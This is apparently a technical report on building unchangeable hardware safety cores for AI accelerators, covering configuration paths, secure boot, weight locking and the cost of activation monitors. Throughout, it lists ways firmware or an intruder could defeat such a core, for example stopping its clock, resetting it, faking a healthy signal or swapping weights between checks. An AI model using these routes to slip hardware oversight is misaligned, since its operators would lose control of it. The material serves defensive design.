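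The remaining weakness is the unit's table of permitted addresses, which software fills in. Firmware that can edit the table can give a device access to the core's memory. If the core reads the accelerator's memory through the same table, the firmware can also point the core to a clean copy of the weights while the accelerator uses a different copy. Reading physical addresses directly is safer, but the core would still have to confirm that the accelerator is using the data at those addresses. A tap on the wires that feed the compute units avoids this problem because those wires carry the data the units are using.

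### The on-chip network

If the core is on the chip's general network, any other unit on that network can send it packets. The changeable part could forge commands under another unit's name, or send so many packets that genuine ones have to wait. A hardwired filter at the core's port can reject every type of packet the core doesn't need. The filter should identify the sender by the port where the packet entered the network, because software can write any name into the packet.

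Fixed turns, like those on Huffmire's shared bus, limit the delay. If the core and 64 compute units take turns of ten clock ticks each, the core waits at most 640 ticks, or about 0.4 microseconds at 1.7 GHz. If the network instead gives priority to whichever unit marks its traffic as most urgent, the core's wait may have no upper limit.

Fixed turns on the network don't help if firmware can switch it off. The core's stop signal should therefore have its own wire to the clock gate. The network would then carry only the data the core observes, and the core could stop the accelerator if that data went missing.

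### Interrupts and message buffers

An interrupt makes a processor leave its current task and run a particular routine. If the routine takes a microsecond, a million interrupts per second will occupy the processor completely. A core made of plain logic has no program to interrupt. If the core contains a processor, the designer can connect the accelerator's signal to a one-bit flag that the core reads on a fixed schedule. Setting the flag more often then takes up no more of the core's time. However, a core that reads its flags once a millisecond may react a millisecond late. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum experiment, the safety monitor also ran on a fixed schedule, once every two milliseconds.

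NVIDIA's Orin, a chip for vehicles and robots, contains a *safety island*. This is a group of processors with separate power and clock that can keep working when the rest of the chip fails. NVIDIA's *Safety Framework and Error Reporting* explains that each reported error interrupts a processor on the island, whose software then informs a microcontroller outside the chip. For two types of storage connection, the queue of error reports holds only one entry, so a critical error that occurs while the chip is reporting a minor one may get lost. NVIDIA suggests that customers treat every error from these connections as critical.

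An attacker who controlled the storage software could hide a serious error from such a queue by sending minor ones. A separate flag for each type of error would prevent this. If each flag stays set until the core reads it, 32 flags can record any combination of 32 error types without overflowing, although they don't record how often the errors occurred or in what order.

A buffer with one entry works well for commands, because only the latest command matters. In the pendulum experiment, each new command replaced the previous one, so no backlog could build up. The monitor also checked that the command was fresh, since a crashed program would leave its last command in the buffer. On the rover, Nesti and colleagues used two one-way buffers. The safe side and the neural network's side could each write to its own buffer but only read the other's.

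Fixing the message length prevents an oversized message from overwriting the memory beside the buffer. But a hijacked accelerator can still send fresh, correctly formatted messages that falsely report normal operation, so the core should rely on its own measurements where possible. The rover's safety monitor, for example, used distances from a laser scanner that only the safe side controlled.

### Reset and error signals

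In the pin example, firmware that could reset the core every nine milliseconds would defeat it, just as stopping its clock would. Designers usually restrict this by giving the protected part its own reset circuit. Texas Instruments' *Implementing Mixed Criticality* describes separate voltage, clock and reset domains for the safety island in its Jacinto chips. A fixed core should reset only when its own power comes on, and the accelerator should not run until the core has started.

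Anyone who can switch the whole board off and on can still reset both. Petrie's security blocks account for this by starting with an allowance of zero. A limit on total operations per day is harder to protect, because the core has to keep its count while the power is off. The island in Orin, for example, has no permanent memory of its own, according to NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)*. A fixed core could record the count in fuses, but each fuse can be used only once.

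If a high voltage means "fault", a cut wire looks the same as a healthy chip, so the error signal can fail without anyone noticing. A safer design uses a regularly changing voltage to mean "healthy" and treats anything else as a fault. The designer must then ensure that only the core can drive that wire, because otherwise firmware could imitate the healthy signal after the core had failed.

Orin's island reports errors to the outside microcontroller through messages and a dedicated error pin. On NVIDIA's IGX boards for robots, this microcontroller is always on and directly controls Orin's power pins, as NVIDIA's *Safety MCU* describes. It can therefore cut the power even if no circuit on the main chip responds.

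### Safety islands and other precedents

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers much of the second direction of the requirement under the term *freedom from interference*. The standard grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Texas Instruments explains that when parts with different grades share a system, a fault in a lower-graded part must not spread to a higher-graded one. The rule is about faults, so a design that satisfies it may still be vulnerable to an attacker who produces signals that no accidental fault would.

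The island in Orin follows this principle. Its processors run the same instructions in pairs, so a fault in one shows up as a mismatch. Firewalls block access from the rest of the chip. In a June 2026 brief on its newer Thor chip, NVIDIA rates the whole chip as compatible with the second of the four IEC 61508 levels for random hardware failures, and its island with the third.

However, the island's function is not fixed. When Orin starts, a bootloader on the main chip copies the island's software into the island's memory. An intruder who took over the bootloader could supply different software unless a signature check blocked it. NVIDIA says the island can also start without its security keys, but warns customers to use this option only during development.

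The German research project ZuSE-KI-Mobil designed a chip with a similar island beside an AI accelerator. *The ZuSE-KI-Mobil AI Accelerator SoC* (Kempf, Hoefer and colleagues, 2023) describes a pair of processors that coordinates the chip's safety features. It also reports that a single flipped bit had a much larger effect on networks trained to resist adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. A core therefore shouldn't rely on a network's training to protect against hardware faults.

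Nesti and colleagues used a hypervisor to separate the neural network from the safe side. In the pendulum experiment, the network had no direct access to the motor or sensors, so every reading and command passed through the safe side. The hypervisor can also divide the cache and reserve memory bandwidth, which limits how much the network can slow the safe side down. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated attack on the rover may not count as a proper cyberattack. The attack tested the speed limits, but not whether an intruder could break through the hypervisor.

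Ye, Feng and Wei studied chips that join a processor to an FPGA in *HISA* (2018). Software on the processor can steal data from circuits on the FPGA, and an untrusted FPGA circuit can falsify data or interrupt the software. HISA uses Arm's TrustZone, which works at the level of the bus, to divide the chip into a secure and a normal part. One set of rules controls access, and another checks the output of circuits. The output checks are necessary because the secure part has to use results from untrusted circuits, which is also why a safety core can't be fully isolated.

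| System | What it separates | Test or evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's island in Orin | Safety processors from the rest of the chip | NVIDIA's own safety rating, ASIL D | Eight processor cores, about 5 MB of memory, own clock and power supply |
| ZuSE-KI-Mobil | Safety processors from the accelerator and main processor | Design published before manufacture | Two processor cores |
| Nesti and colleagues | Control and monitoring software from a neural network | Pendulum and rover; 10,000 timed exchanges between the two sides | One or two of four processor cores; 10 microseconds or less for over 99% of exchanges |
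| HISA | Secure software and FPGA circuits from untrusted ones | Four FPGA circuits on a real chip | Minimal loss of speed and power, according to Ye and colleagues |
| *A Design Flow to Securely Isolate FPGA Bus Transactions in Heterogeneous SoCs* | Two deep-learning processors from time-critical circuits | Railway application | Two extra circuit designs and a memory management unit |

Nesti and colleagues also mention that a hypervisor takes engineering effort, since it needs specialised knowledge, configuration and tools. All five systems are good precedents for restricting connections. But they rely on software or reconfigurable logic for their safety functions, so they are not good precedents for a core that nobody can change.

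### If messages stop

A core that depends on messages needs a rule for what to do when they stop. They may stop because of an attack, a broken cable or a crashed program, and the core usually can't distinguish these causes. If the rule is to let the chip continue, an attacker can defeat the core by cutting the connection. If the rule is to halt the chip, every broken cable causes an outage, and an attacker can cause one deliberately.

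In a data centre, halting is usually the better choice. An operator who saves a training run every thirty minutes loses at most thirty minutes of work, and other machines can serve a chatbot's users. Halting does more harm if one stopped chip stalls a whole group, or if a hospital depends on the service. A single failure at the authoriser could also halt every chip that needs its licences.

A grace period reduces the number of outages but delays the stop. If each licence lasts an hour, a two-hour network failure will halt every chip that depends on the link. With day-long licences, most chips would keep running through the failure, but a chip could run for up to a day after the authoriser decided to stop it. The right length depends on how much harm the chip could do in that time, which a designer would have to estimate before wiring in a limit.

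Halting the computer in a moving vehicle can be dangerous because it may leave nothing steering. If the learned controller stops sending commands, the core should disconnect it and let a simple backup controller brake or steer. The backup therefore needs a clock and a power supply that keep running when the core stops the AI accelerator.

Nesti and colleagues experimented with a pendulum and a rover. The pendulum needed its backup controller to stay upright, while the rover could just stop. After the rover stopped, a person had to confirm that it was safe for the neural network to regain control. A car on a motorway falls between these cases, because it can stop, but a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard.

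A vehicle needs to respond less urgently when an outside authoriser stops sending messages than when its steering controller does. If a licence expires during a journey, the core could let the car finish the trip and prevent it from starting another. The core would need a trustworthy signal that the car is parked, for instance directly from a wheel sensor. Otherwise, the changeable part could keep the car running by falsely reporting that the journey was still in progress.

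## Which configuration paths must be closed?

A core with restricted data connections can still fail if someone rewrites its logic, raises its limit or stops its clock. Each of these changes requires a configuration path. Chips have many such paths because manufacturers and owners need to test, tune and repair finished hardware.

| Path | What it can alter | Who can normally write to it | How to close or limit it | What closing it costs |
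|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitstream loading | All reconfigurable logic on an FPGA | Whoever controls the boot memory, or holds the key if the FPGA checks for one | Accept only one signed bitstream | New circuits and repairs |
| Internal configuration port | Parts of an FPGA while it runs | A controller circuit or software on the chip | Hardwired address filter, or no port | Swapping circuits during operation |
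| Firmware and microcode updates | What the chip's processors do | The vendor, sometimes together with the owner | Signatures and a minimum version | Fixes for bugs |
| One-time fuses | Keys, minimum versions, permissions, calibration | The factory; later, boot code or trusted firmware | Permanently disable the programming circuit | Cancelling stolen keys, blocking old firmware |
| Debug and test ports | Any register or memory they reach | Factory and repair staff | Keep the core off them; lock them after testing | Diagnosis of faulty chips |
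| Voltage, clock and thermal settings | Speed, and whether circuits compute correctly | Management firmware | Separate supply and clock for the core; hardwired ranges | Some energy savings |
| Loading of weights | The model's behaviour | Software that can write to the accelerator's memory | Mask ROM, or a check followed by a lock | Retraining and quick changes of model |

Every path in the table must be closed to the core, but the rest of the chip can usually stay open to signed or limited changes. Most of these paths serve the whole chip, so the designer must block each one from reaching the core.

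### Partial reconfiguration on an FPGA

Partial reconfiguration lets engineers replace one circuit on an FPGA while the others keep running. They divide the chip into a static region, whose circuits stay the same, and one or more replaceable regions. The static region usually contains a controller that manages the replacement and the connections to memory and the outside world. A replaceable region might run one neural network and later a different one.

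A typical change has four steps:

1. The controller tells the old circuit to accept no more work and waits for it to finish.
2. A small circuit in the static region, called a decoupler, disconnects the replaceable region and holds the signals that came from it at fixed, safe values.
3. The controller sends a partial bitstream, which covers only the replaceable region, to the FPGA's internal configuration port. The port writes it into the configuration memory.
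4. The controller resets the new circuit, and the decoupler reconnects it.

The decoupler is necessary because a half-loaded region contains neither the old circuit nor the new one, so its outputs can take any value. If the port writes four bytes per tick at 100 MHz, a 4 MB partial bitstream takes a million ticks, or ten milliseconds, to load. During that time, a stray pulse could start a memory write or add to a safety core's count if there were no decoupler.

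A decoupler can also keep a safety core from detecting activity in the replaceable region. Suppose the core counts operations by monitoring a wire from that region. If software can leave the decoupler switched on for that wire alone, the circuit loaded there will keep computing while the core counts nothing. The designer can prevent this by connecting the decoupler's control signal to the region's clock gate, so that the region cannot compute while the decoupler is holding any of its signals.

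### Why the static region is not fixed

"Static" means only that the planned changes do not alter the region. Its circuits are still defined by settings in the configuration memory, which most FPGAs load from a file each time they power on.

An FPGA builds its logic from lookup tables, small memories that store the output for every combination of inputs. In the pin example, the accelerator's clock should run if the voltage is present or if the counter has not yet reached its limit. With two yes-or-no inputs, the lookup table stores four bits, in this case 0111. The 0 is the output when both inputs are no, and it stops the clock. If someone changes that bit, the table becomes 1111 and the clock never stops.

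In reconfigurable logic, a stored table of bits defines each gate. A bitstream can rewrite that table, and radiation occasionally flips its bits. In hardwired logic, the same gate is a few transistors with permanent connections, so there is no table to rewrite.

The design software normally gives a partial bitstream only addresses inside the replaceable region. But the configuration memory covers the whole chip, and a port that accepts any address can also rewrite the static region. A filter could reject addresses that belong to the core, but it would have to be hardwired, because a filter in reconfigurable logic could itself be rewritten. Removing the port is simpler, but then it can't be used to erase old configurations. If the chip has spare hardwired logic, the best solution is to build the core there.

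### Locking the bitstream

Coughlin, Cusack and colleagues point out in *Breaking the Trust Dependence on Third Party Processes for Reconfigurable Secure Hardware* (2019) that FPGAs don't protect their configuration by default. Manufacturers therefore added bitstream protection, which makes the chip accept only configuration files encrypted or signed with a particular key. As with signed firmware, whoever has the key controls the configuration, and a government could order them to hand it over.

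Coughlin and colleagues designed a system in which no outside party holds the signing key, and built it on a Xilinx Zynq UltraScale+ FPGA. A setup program runs once on the chip. It generates a key pair, signs a single bitstream with the private key, stores that key where only the chip can reach it, and writes the public key into the boot system. After a restart, the chip loads only that bitstream, and not even the manufacturer can directly replace it.

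The circuit in the bitstream controls the signing of its successor. It could require a signature from the manufacturer and a PIN from the user, for example. It could also discard the private key, so that nobody could ever sign another bitstream. A developer would then get a nearly fixed circuit from an ordinary FPGA without paying for new masks.

The result is still weaker than hardwired logic. Coughlin and colleagues assume that the manufacturer is trustworthy during setup, and they exclude design bugs and side channels from their analysis. The lock controls only what the chip loads at startup, so a designer would have to close the internal port separately. The lock also depends on the FPGA's own protection circuits. In 2020 researchers showed that an attacker could defeat the bitstream protection on an older family of Xilinx FPGAs, and Xilinx couldn't repair the chips already in use because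 the flaw was in the silicon.

### Secure boot

Firmware needs a different kind of protection because vendors expect to update it. In *secure boot*, fixed code checks the signature on the next piece of code before running it, and that piece can then check the one after it.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open root of trust that works this way for data-centre chips, including GPUs and other accelerators. Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD are partners in the project, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 of the hardware design in October 2025. The circuit has its own small processor and should take up less than one square millimetre of a large chip.

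The fixed parts of Caliptra are its circuits and its ROM. Its firmware comes in two pieces that the vendor can update. The piece that runs first can change only when the chip restarts from power-off. The other, which provides services to the rest of the chip, can also change while the chip is running. Both the vendor and the chip's owner sign each release. Before running it, the ROM goes through these checks:

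1. It hashes the list of vendor keys supplied with the firmware and compares the result with a value in the fuses.
2. It makes sure that the fuses don't mark the chosen key as cancelled.
3. It verifies the vendor's signature and the owner's.
4. It hashes both pieces of firmware and compares the results with the signed values.
5. It compares the release's security version with the minimum stored in the fuses.

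The signatures cover a short header that contains the hash of a table, and the table contains the hash of each piece of firmware. Changing one bit of the firmware changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one in the table. If the table is changed to match, its own hash no longer matches the one in the signed header.

OpenTitan, another open root of trust, has a similar division. The factory sets the contents of its ROM while making the silicon wafer, according to OpenTitan's *ROM*. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* adds that this ROM contains public keys that nobody can update. The ROM uses these keys to check ROM_EXT, the first stage that can change. ROM_EXT then checks the owner's code and locks access to critical parts of the chip before handing over control, according to OpenTitan's *ROM_EXT*. Even the owner cannot change some of the stages, so someone who buys a used chip has to trust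 its manufacturer but not its previous owners.

Secure boot can protect the firmware around a safety core, but it can't replace the core. It verifies who approved the code, but an attacker may still exploit a bug in that code to take control after startup. Caliptra also has a narrower role than a safety core. CHIPS Alliance doesn't require it to process data at the speed of the chip's main traffic. If Caliptra has a fatal error during normal operation, the rest of the chip isn't required to respond immediately, whereas the accelerator should stop if its safety core fails.

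The check can also fail. Processors contain *microcode*, low-level code that determines how they carry out some instructions, and manufacturers issue signed updates to it. In 2025 Google researchers disclosed that some AMD processors could accept microcode that AMD had not approved. OSV's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026), a notice in a public database of software flaws, reports that a weakness in Caliptra's 2.1 ROM could let altered firmware past its check. A manufacturer can correct a ROM for future chips, but some other part of the system must protect chips already made with the faulty version.

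These failures are a good reason to build a safety core from plain logic, with no firmware to replace. Petrie and Aarne instead propose a monitoring processor that would accept updates from authorised parties, because AI technology and the rules for it change quickly. Their processor would be easier to correct than a fixed core, but it would depend on the update check to keep out unauthorised changes.

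### Recording changes

If a path has to stay open, the chip can at least keep a record of its use. Caliptra has 32 registers for this purpose. Software cannot write a value directly into one of them. It can only submit a new measurement m, usually the hash of some code, which the hardware combines with the old value R:

**new R = H(R, m),**

where H is a hash function.

Suppose version B of some firmware has a security hole, and a chip has gone from version A to B and then to C without restarting. The register now contains H(H(H(0, A), B), C). If the chip had gone straight from A to C, the register would contain a different value, H(H(0, A), C). The chip also keeps an ordinary list of its updates. A remote inspector can recompute the register's value from that list, and if someone has deleted B, the two values won't match.

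The inspector learns from this record that B ran, and can stop trusting the chip until it restarts. But the record doesn't prevent B from doing damage in the meantime, so it suits the firmware around the core better than the core itself.

### Refusing old firmware

Old firmware keeps its valid signature, so the chip needs to reject versions below a set minimum, as it would for signed adapters. Engineers call this *rollback protection*.

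CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* requires the fuses to store this minimum as a row of ones, so 3 is 0111 and 4 is 1111. Each increase blows one more fuse, and blowing a fuse can never lower the number. Ordinary binary doesn't work well because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean restoring two blown fuses. Caliptra reserves 128 fuses for its own firmware's minimum. A vendor that raised the minimum four times a year would use them up after 32 years, and the chip would then keep enforcing the last value.

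The minimum doesn't have to rise with every release. For Caliptra's companion processors, a vendor can issue version 10 with a minimum of 7, which lets the owner go back to versions 7, 8 or 9 if the new one causes trouble. Only code in ROM may blow these fuses, and it does so before any updatable firmware runs. Otherwise a hijacked program could raise the minimum above every existing release and make the chip useless. If the vendor raises the minimum too far by mistake, nobody can lower it, so the vendor has to issue new firmware with a high enough version number.

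One of the system's fuses removes a protection when blown, instead of adding one. It turns off rollback protection for manufacturers that handle rollback elsewhere, and CHIPS Alliance warns them never to blow it on finished chips that rely on the protection. A safety core should not have such a fuse.

If a core must store settings in fuses, blowing a fuse should only make the core stricter. In the pin example, four fuses could each allow 2.5 milliseconds of delay while intact, for a total of ten milliseconds. Someone who gained access to the programming circuit could shorten the delay, or reduce it to zero and halt the chip, but could not lengthen it.

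### ROM that accepts patches

Code that a chip's documentation describes as ROM may still be patchable. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes a version of OpenTitan that has two ROMs and is meant for use inside larger chips. Nobody can patch the base ROM. The second ROM contains startup code specific to each chip, and the manufacturer can change what that code does by writing a signed patch into fuses.

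At startup, the base ROM checks the patch's signature and copies the new instructions into SRAM. It then sets up a redirecting circuit between the processor and its memory and locks it until the next reset. When the processor fetches an instruction from a patched address, the circuit supplies one from SRAM instead, leaving the ROM's contents unchanged. A patch can override up to 32 places in the ROM, each 4 to 32 bytes long, and a replacement can jump to a longer program.

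OpenTitan's example replaces an instruction that adds 10 to a number with one that adds 11. If the pin core took its ten-millisecond limit from an instruction in such a ROM, the manufacturer could lengthen the delay in the same way. An auditor therefore has to check the ROM's contents and look for a redirecting circuit.

OpenTitan's designers allowed patches because the second ROM has to be written anew for each chip, which makes mistakes more likely, and because chips made with the most advanced processes may have no built-in flash memory for replaceable code. They expect manufacturers to apply most patches in the factory and to patch chips in the field only in rare emergencies. Leaving the redirecting circuit out of a safety core would close this path, but any mistake in the ROM would then be permanent.

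### Debug and test ports

To find defective chips, factories usually build in a *scan chain*, which links the chip's storage cells into a long row during testing. The tester can then push any values into the cells, run the chip for one clock tick and read the results. If the chain passes through the pin core's 25-bit counter, anyone who can start test mode can set the counter to zero whenever it nears the limit. A debug port, which lets engineers examine and control a processor, can give just as much control.

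OpenTitan's base ROM requires a computer to prove its identity before debugging the chip. Caliptra locks its debug port on finished chips. If someone unlocks the port, the hardware erases Caliptra's secrets before the port opens, and locking it again requires a full restart. Erasing secrets works well for a root of trust, whose main assets are its keys. A safety core with only a public key has no secrets to erase, so it instead needs protection against changes to its counter and output.

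The pin core is simple enough that it needs no scan chain. A tester can remove the voltage from the pin and measure how long the clock keeps running. In those ten milliseconds, the counter passes through every value it normally uses. This test needs only the chip's ordinary pins, and an operator can repeat it years later. A core that verifies signatures has far more internal states, so testing it through ordinary pins would find fewer of its defects. Its designer could add a built-in self-test with known correct and incorrect signatures, but that would add circuitry to verify.

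The accelerator's own debug ports can stay open for repairs if they cannot reach the core. The designer has to check the clock gate in particular. If a debug port can force the gate open, the accelerator will keep running even when the core correctly decides to stop it.

### Voltage, clock and temperature

Management firmware changes an accelerator's voltage and clock speed all the time to save energy. The power that switching transistors use is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage multiplied by the clock speed:

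**P ∝ V²f.**

Lowering the voltage and clock frequency by 10% each cuts dynamic power by 27% (0.9² × 0.9 = 0.73) for a 10% loss of speed. Permanently fixing the accelerator's settings would give up these savings. It would also prevent the manufacturer from setting a slightly higher voltage on chips that need it.

A better approach is to give the core its own supply and clock, with no adjustable settings, and to limit the accelerator's settings with a hardwired clamp like the one for motor commands. If the safe range is 0.7 to 0.9 volts, the clamp turns a request for 1.2 volts into 0.9. But the voltage regulator is often a separate component on the circuit board, and other devices may be able to send it commands directly. A clamp on the die can't block those, so the chip also needs a detector that stops the accelerator when the actual voltage leaves the safe range.

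The core's own clock can contain a hidden configuration path. Small on-chip oscillators vary from chip to chip, so factories often correct them with a calibration setting. If software can rewrite that setting, it can slow the clock. Suppose an uncalibrated oscillator could run up to 20% fast or slow. The pin core would then stop the accelerator after roughly 8 to 12.5 milliseconds. If that is accurate enough, the designer can leave out the calibration and close the path completely. The choice is harder for a core that has to measure a month, because the same error could amount to about a week.

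Temperature limits also need protection. Accelerators slow down or shut off when they get too hot, and firmware often sets the threshold. A hijacked program could raise it and let heat damage the chip, including the safety core. The designer can let firmware choose any threshold below a hardwired maximum, provided that it cannot recalibrate the sensor used to enforce that maximum.

Roots of trust don't necessarily solve these problems. OpenTitan's boot design assumes that voltages and clocks are stable before its processor starts, and it relies on other parts of the chip to protect against deliberate disturbance. It also gives clock settings and the order in which voltages rise at startup as examples of what belongs in the second, patchable ROM.

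### Checking weights

On an ordinary accelerator, anyone who can write to the HBM can change the model. A safety core can restrict this by hashing the weights after loading and comparing the result with an approved value, as it would for a signed adapter. If the approved value is in mask ROM, the chip can only ever accept one set of weights. If the core instead checks a signature on the value, the keyholder can approve new models.

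A model with 8 billion two-byte weights takes up 16 GB. If the core can hash 100 GB per second, the check takes

**16 GB ÷ 100 GB/s = 0.16 seconds.**

The simple SHA-256 circuit suggested for adapters would take over nine seconds to hash the weights, even at 1.7 GHz. Several circuits can't split the work of an ordinary SHA-256 hash, because each step needs the result of the one before. The core can instead divide the weights into 16,000 blocks of 1 MB, hash about sixty blocks at a time, and then hash the list of results. The list is only 512 KB, so the last step takes about 0.3 milliseconds. The sixty circuits would make the core larger, but they are identical, so engineers would need to verify only one design.

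As with adapters, the result holds only if nothing, including other devices and the accelerator's own software, can rewrite the memory after the check. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia lets third-party devices access HBM directly, except in its confidential computing mode, which protects customers' data from the data centre's operator.

Repeating the check every minute would use only about 0.3% of the chip's time, even if the chip stopped computing during each check. But an attacker could change the weights just after one check and restore them before the next. Checking at random times would make this riskier for the attacker without preventing it.

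A hardwired lock is stronger. Once the check succeeds, the memory controller blocks all writes to the weights until the next reset. After a reset, the compute units stay stopped until the core has checked the memory again. The lock must not cover the key-value cache or other working data.

The compute units also have to take their weights from the locked memory. Otherwise firmware could leave the approved weights untouched and direct the units to a different model in unlocked memory. This is hard to prevent on a general-purpose GPU, where a multiplication takes two grids of numbers and nothing in the circuit identifies one of them as weights. A weight-stationary array, the type that TechInsights believes Jalapeño uses, loads its weights separately from the data that flow past them. If the weights and data had separate wiring, the designer could connect the weight inputs only to the locked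 memory.

Locking suits some uses of the chip better than others. A chatbot that runs the same model for weeks would lose a fraction of a second at each restart. A cloud provider that switches models every few seconds would lose much more time, because each change would need a reset and a new check. A chip that trains models could not use the lock, because training rewrites the weights at every step.

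## How much must the core see, and what does that cost in bandwidth?

The pin core needs almost no data. A core that checks a model's answers has to receive the text, and one that looks for warning signs inside the model has to receive millions of numbers per second.

The amount of data the core must handle also depends on where it sits. An ordinary accelerator running Llama 3.1 8B with 16-bit weights for a single user reads about 16 GB from memory to produce one token, and a core beside the memory would have to keep up with that traffic. A core at the chip's output would handle only the token itself, which takes up about two bytes.

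### The flexHEG interlock

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes putting a checker directly on the data path. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a system that lets AI developers prove how they have used their chips without revealing their models. The checker is the updatable monitoring processor mentioned earlier, which the paper calls the *guarantee processor*. In the version meant to give the strongest guarantees, this processor has direct access to an *interlock*, a component on the only path for data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator. The idea goes back at least to the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), which lists an accelerator interlock among the inputs to a compliance processor.

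A fixed core could take the same position and would face the same data rates.

The main advantage of this position is that the checker can treat the accelerator as a black box. Data can't bypass an interlock on the only path, whereas a device that reads the accelerator's memory from outside may receive false data from a component along the way. An interlock can also trace how accelerators work together, which matters because one accelerator may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication even if it is part of a huge training run.

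An interlock must be as fast as the path it guards, so faster accelerators may need a new interlock. This is less of a drawback for a core on the accelerator's own die, because each new generation of chip would include a new core anyway.

Petrie and Aarne list four possible locations for the core: a block on the accelerator die, a chiplet beside it, part of the HBM, or a separate component that relays network traffic. The requirements are stricter closer to the compute units, where bandwidth is higher and space is tighter. On an Nvidia H100, about 3 TB per second can pass between the die and its memory, 900 GB per second between accelerators over NVLink, and 128 GB per second to the wider system over PCI Express. Moving the memory further from the die to make room for the core would slow every memory access.

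For existing accelerators, Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network interface controller, which connects a machine to the data-centre network. Current controllers handle up to 100 GB per second, and Amazon already puts its own controllers in Nvidia's racks. But much of the traffic would not pass through a core there. The 72 accelerators in Nvidia's NVL72 rack exchange data over NVLink, so a model could run entirely within the rack and send only its inputs and outputs through the network controllers.

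### The cost of encryption

An interlock can also encrypt the data that leaves the accelerator, so that only approved devices can read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computing this would take. The encryption method AES-256 puts each piece of data through 14 rounds of about four operations, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Checking that nobody has altered the data adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, so

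**share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵).**

| Traffic to encrypt | Bytes per second | Operations per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 3 TB | 225 trillion | 11% |
| Between accelerators (NVLink) | 900 GB | 67.5 trillion | 3% |
| To the wider system (PCI Express) | 128 GB | 9.6 trillion | 0.5% |

The report's formula for PCI Express mistakenly repeats the memory rate of 3 TB per second, but its result of 0.5% is correct for 128 GB.

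These percentages are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits might need less power and space. Such circuits can also add very little delay, because in the mode that Petrie and Aarne recommend, the circuit prepares a stream of secret bits before the data arrives and then combines the two in a single step.

### One model at full speed

Taalas claims that HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens per second, which makes it a demanding example. The model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so a token number takes 17 bits. The output is therefore 17,000 × 17 = 289,000 bits per second, or about 36 kB per second.

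Each of the model's 32 layers produces 4,096 numbers per token, called *activations*. At 16 bits per activation and 17,000 tokens per second, one layer produces 4,096 × 2 × 17,000 bytes per second, or 139 MB/s. All 32 layers together produce 4.5 GB/s.

The simplest way to check activations is with a *linear classifier*, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The table compares this with simpler checks and with a second language model of the same size that reads the output.

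| What the core reads | Data per second | Check | Multiplications per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pulse per token | 17,000 pulses | Counter with a limit | None |
| Output tokens | 36 kB | Comparison with a fixed list | None |
| Activations of one layer | 139 MB | Linear classifier | 70 million |
| Activations of all 32 layers | 4.5 GB | Linear classifier on each layer | 2.2 billion |
| Output tokens | 36 kB | Second model with 8 billion weights | 136 trillion |

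The amount of data the core reads poorly predicts how large the core must be. The second model reads less than 1/100,000 as much data as the classifiers on all 32 layers, but it needs about 60,000 times as many multiplications because it has to interpret the text itself.

Two multipliers running at 1.7 GHz could keep up with all 32 classifiers. At 10 MHz, the slow clock that would help a core withstand voltage drops, the same work would take about 220 multipliers. The classifiers' weights would fit into 262 kB of mask ROM. The second model would need about 80,000 multipliers at 1.7 GHz and storage for its 8 billion weights. Hardware of that size would be more like another accelerator than a safety core.

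The computation needed for encryption is a reason to put a core that reads activations on the same die. If the activations were sent to another chip over an encrypted link, encrypting them at 75 operations per byte would take about 330 billion operations per second, roughly 150 times as many as classifying them.

### Measured costs of monitoring

In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) build monitors with very simple decision rules. They use a tool that translates a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Each monitor turns a few of these features into yes-or-no values and combines them with logic gates. One example flags a message as spam if it contains an offer anywhere, unless it ends with a person's name.

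Spanioli and David's smallest monitors use an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 gates. The gates need almost no computation, but computing the features takes about 14,000 multiplications per token, or 240 million per second at HC1's speed. When they ran 1,000 monitors beside a model with 9 billion weights, the model kept 97–98% of its normal speed. Some of the 1,000 were dummies that only added load, so the test measured the effect on speed but not the monitors' accuracy.

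A fixed core that applied such a rule would have to do the multiplications that compute the features. If the accelerator did them instead, the core would receive only about four bits per token, or 8.5 kB per second, but software that controls the accelerator could falsify those bits. A core that ran many monitors would also need connections to most of the model's layers. Spanioli and David's method selected features from 40 of the model's 42 layers.

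Accuracy is a bigger problem. The monitors were right 80.5% of the time on average across 24 tasks, compared with 83.8% for the best classifiers that used activations directly. The monitors did well at recognising topics and moods, but worse when the answer depended on how two statements were related. In one second, HC1 can write 34 answers of 500 tokens each, so a monitor with the same error rate on real traffic would make nearly seven mistakes. The tasks were standard benchmarks, such as detecting spam and clickbait, and Spanioli and David haven't tested the monitors on AI agents doing unsafe things.

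*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that classifiers trained for one purpose, working on a model's activations, outperformed language models used as judges at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Having a language model judge the 8% of cases that were hardest to classify reduced errors further, though the margins of error were wide. In the HC1 example, sending 8% of the output to the second model would take about 11 trillion multiplications per second, compared with 136 trillion for all of it. The 11 trillion is still about 5,000 times what the linear classifiers need.

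A separate checking model also needs its own memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compares memory use for a model with 3 billion weights. The system peaked at 6.5 to 7.0 GB with classifiers attached to the model, compared with 8.0 to 22.8 GB with a separate model to screen prompts.

*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) avoids loading a separate model by reusing a module that some language models already have for guessing several tokens ahead. On a test of unsafe prompts in several languages, the resulting classifier matched or beat specialised safety models with 8 billion weights. The classifier adds almost no computation because it uses the key-value cache already in the accelerator's memory. A safety core could safely use this cache only if a hardwired lock prevented software from altering it.

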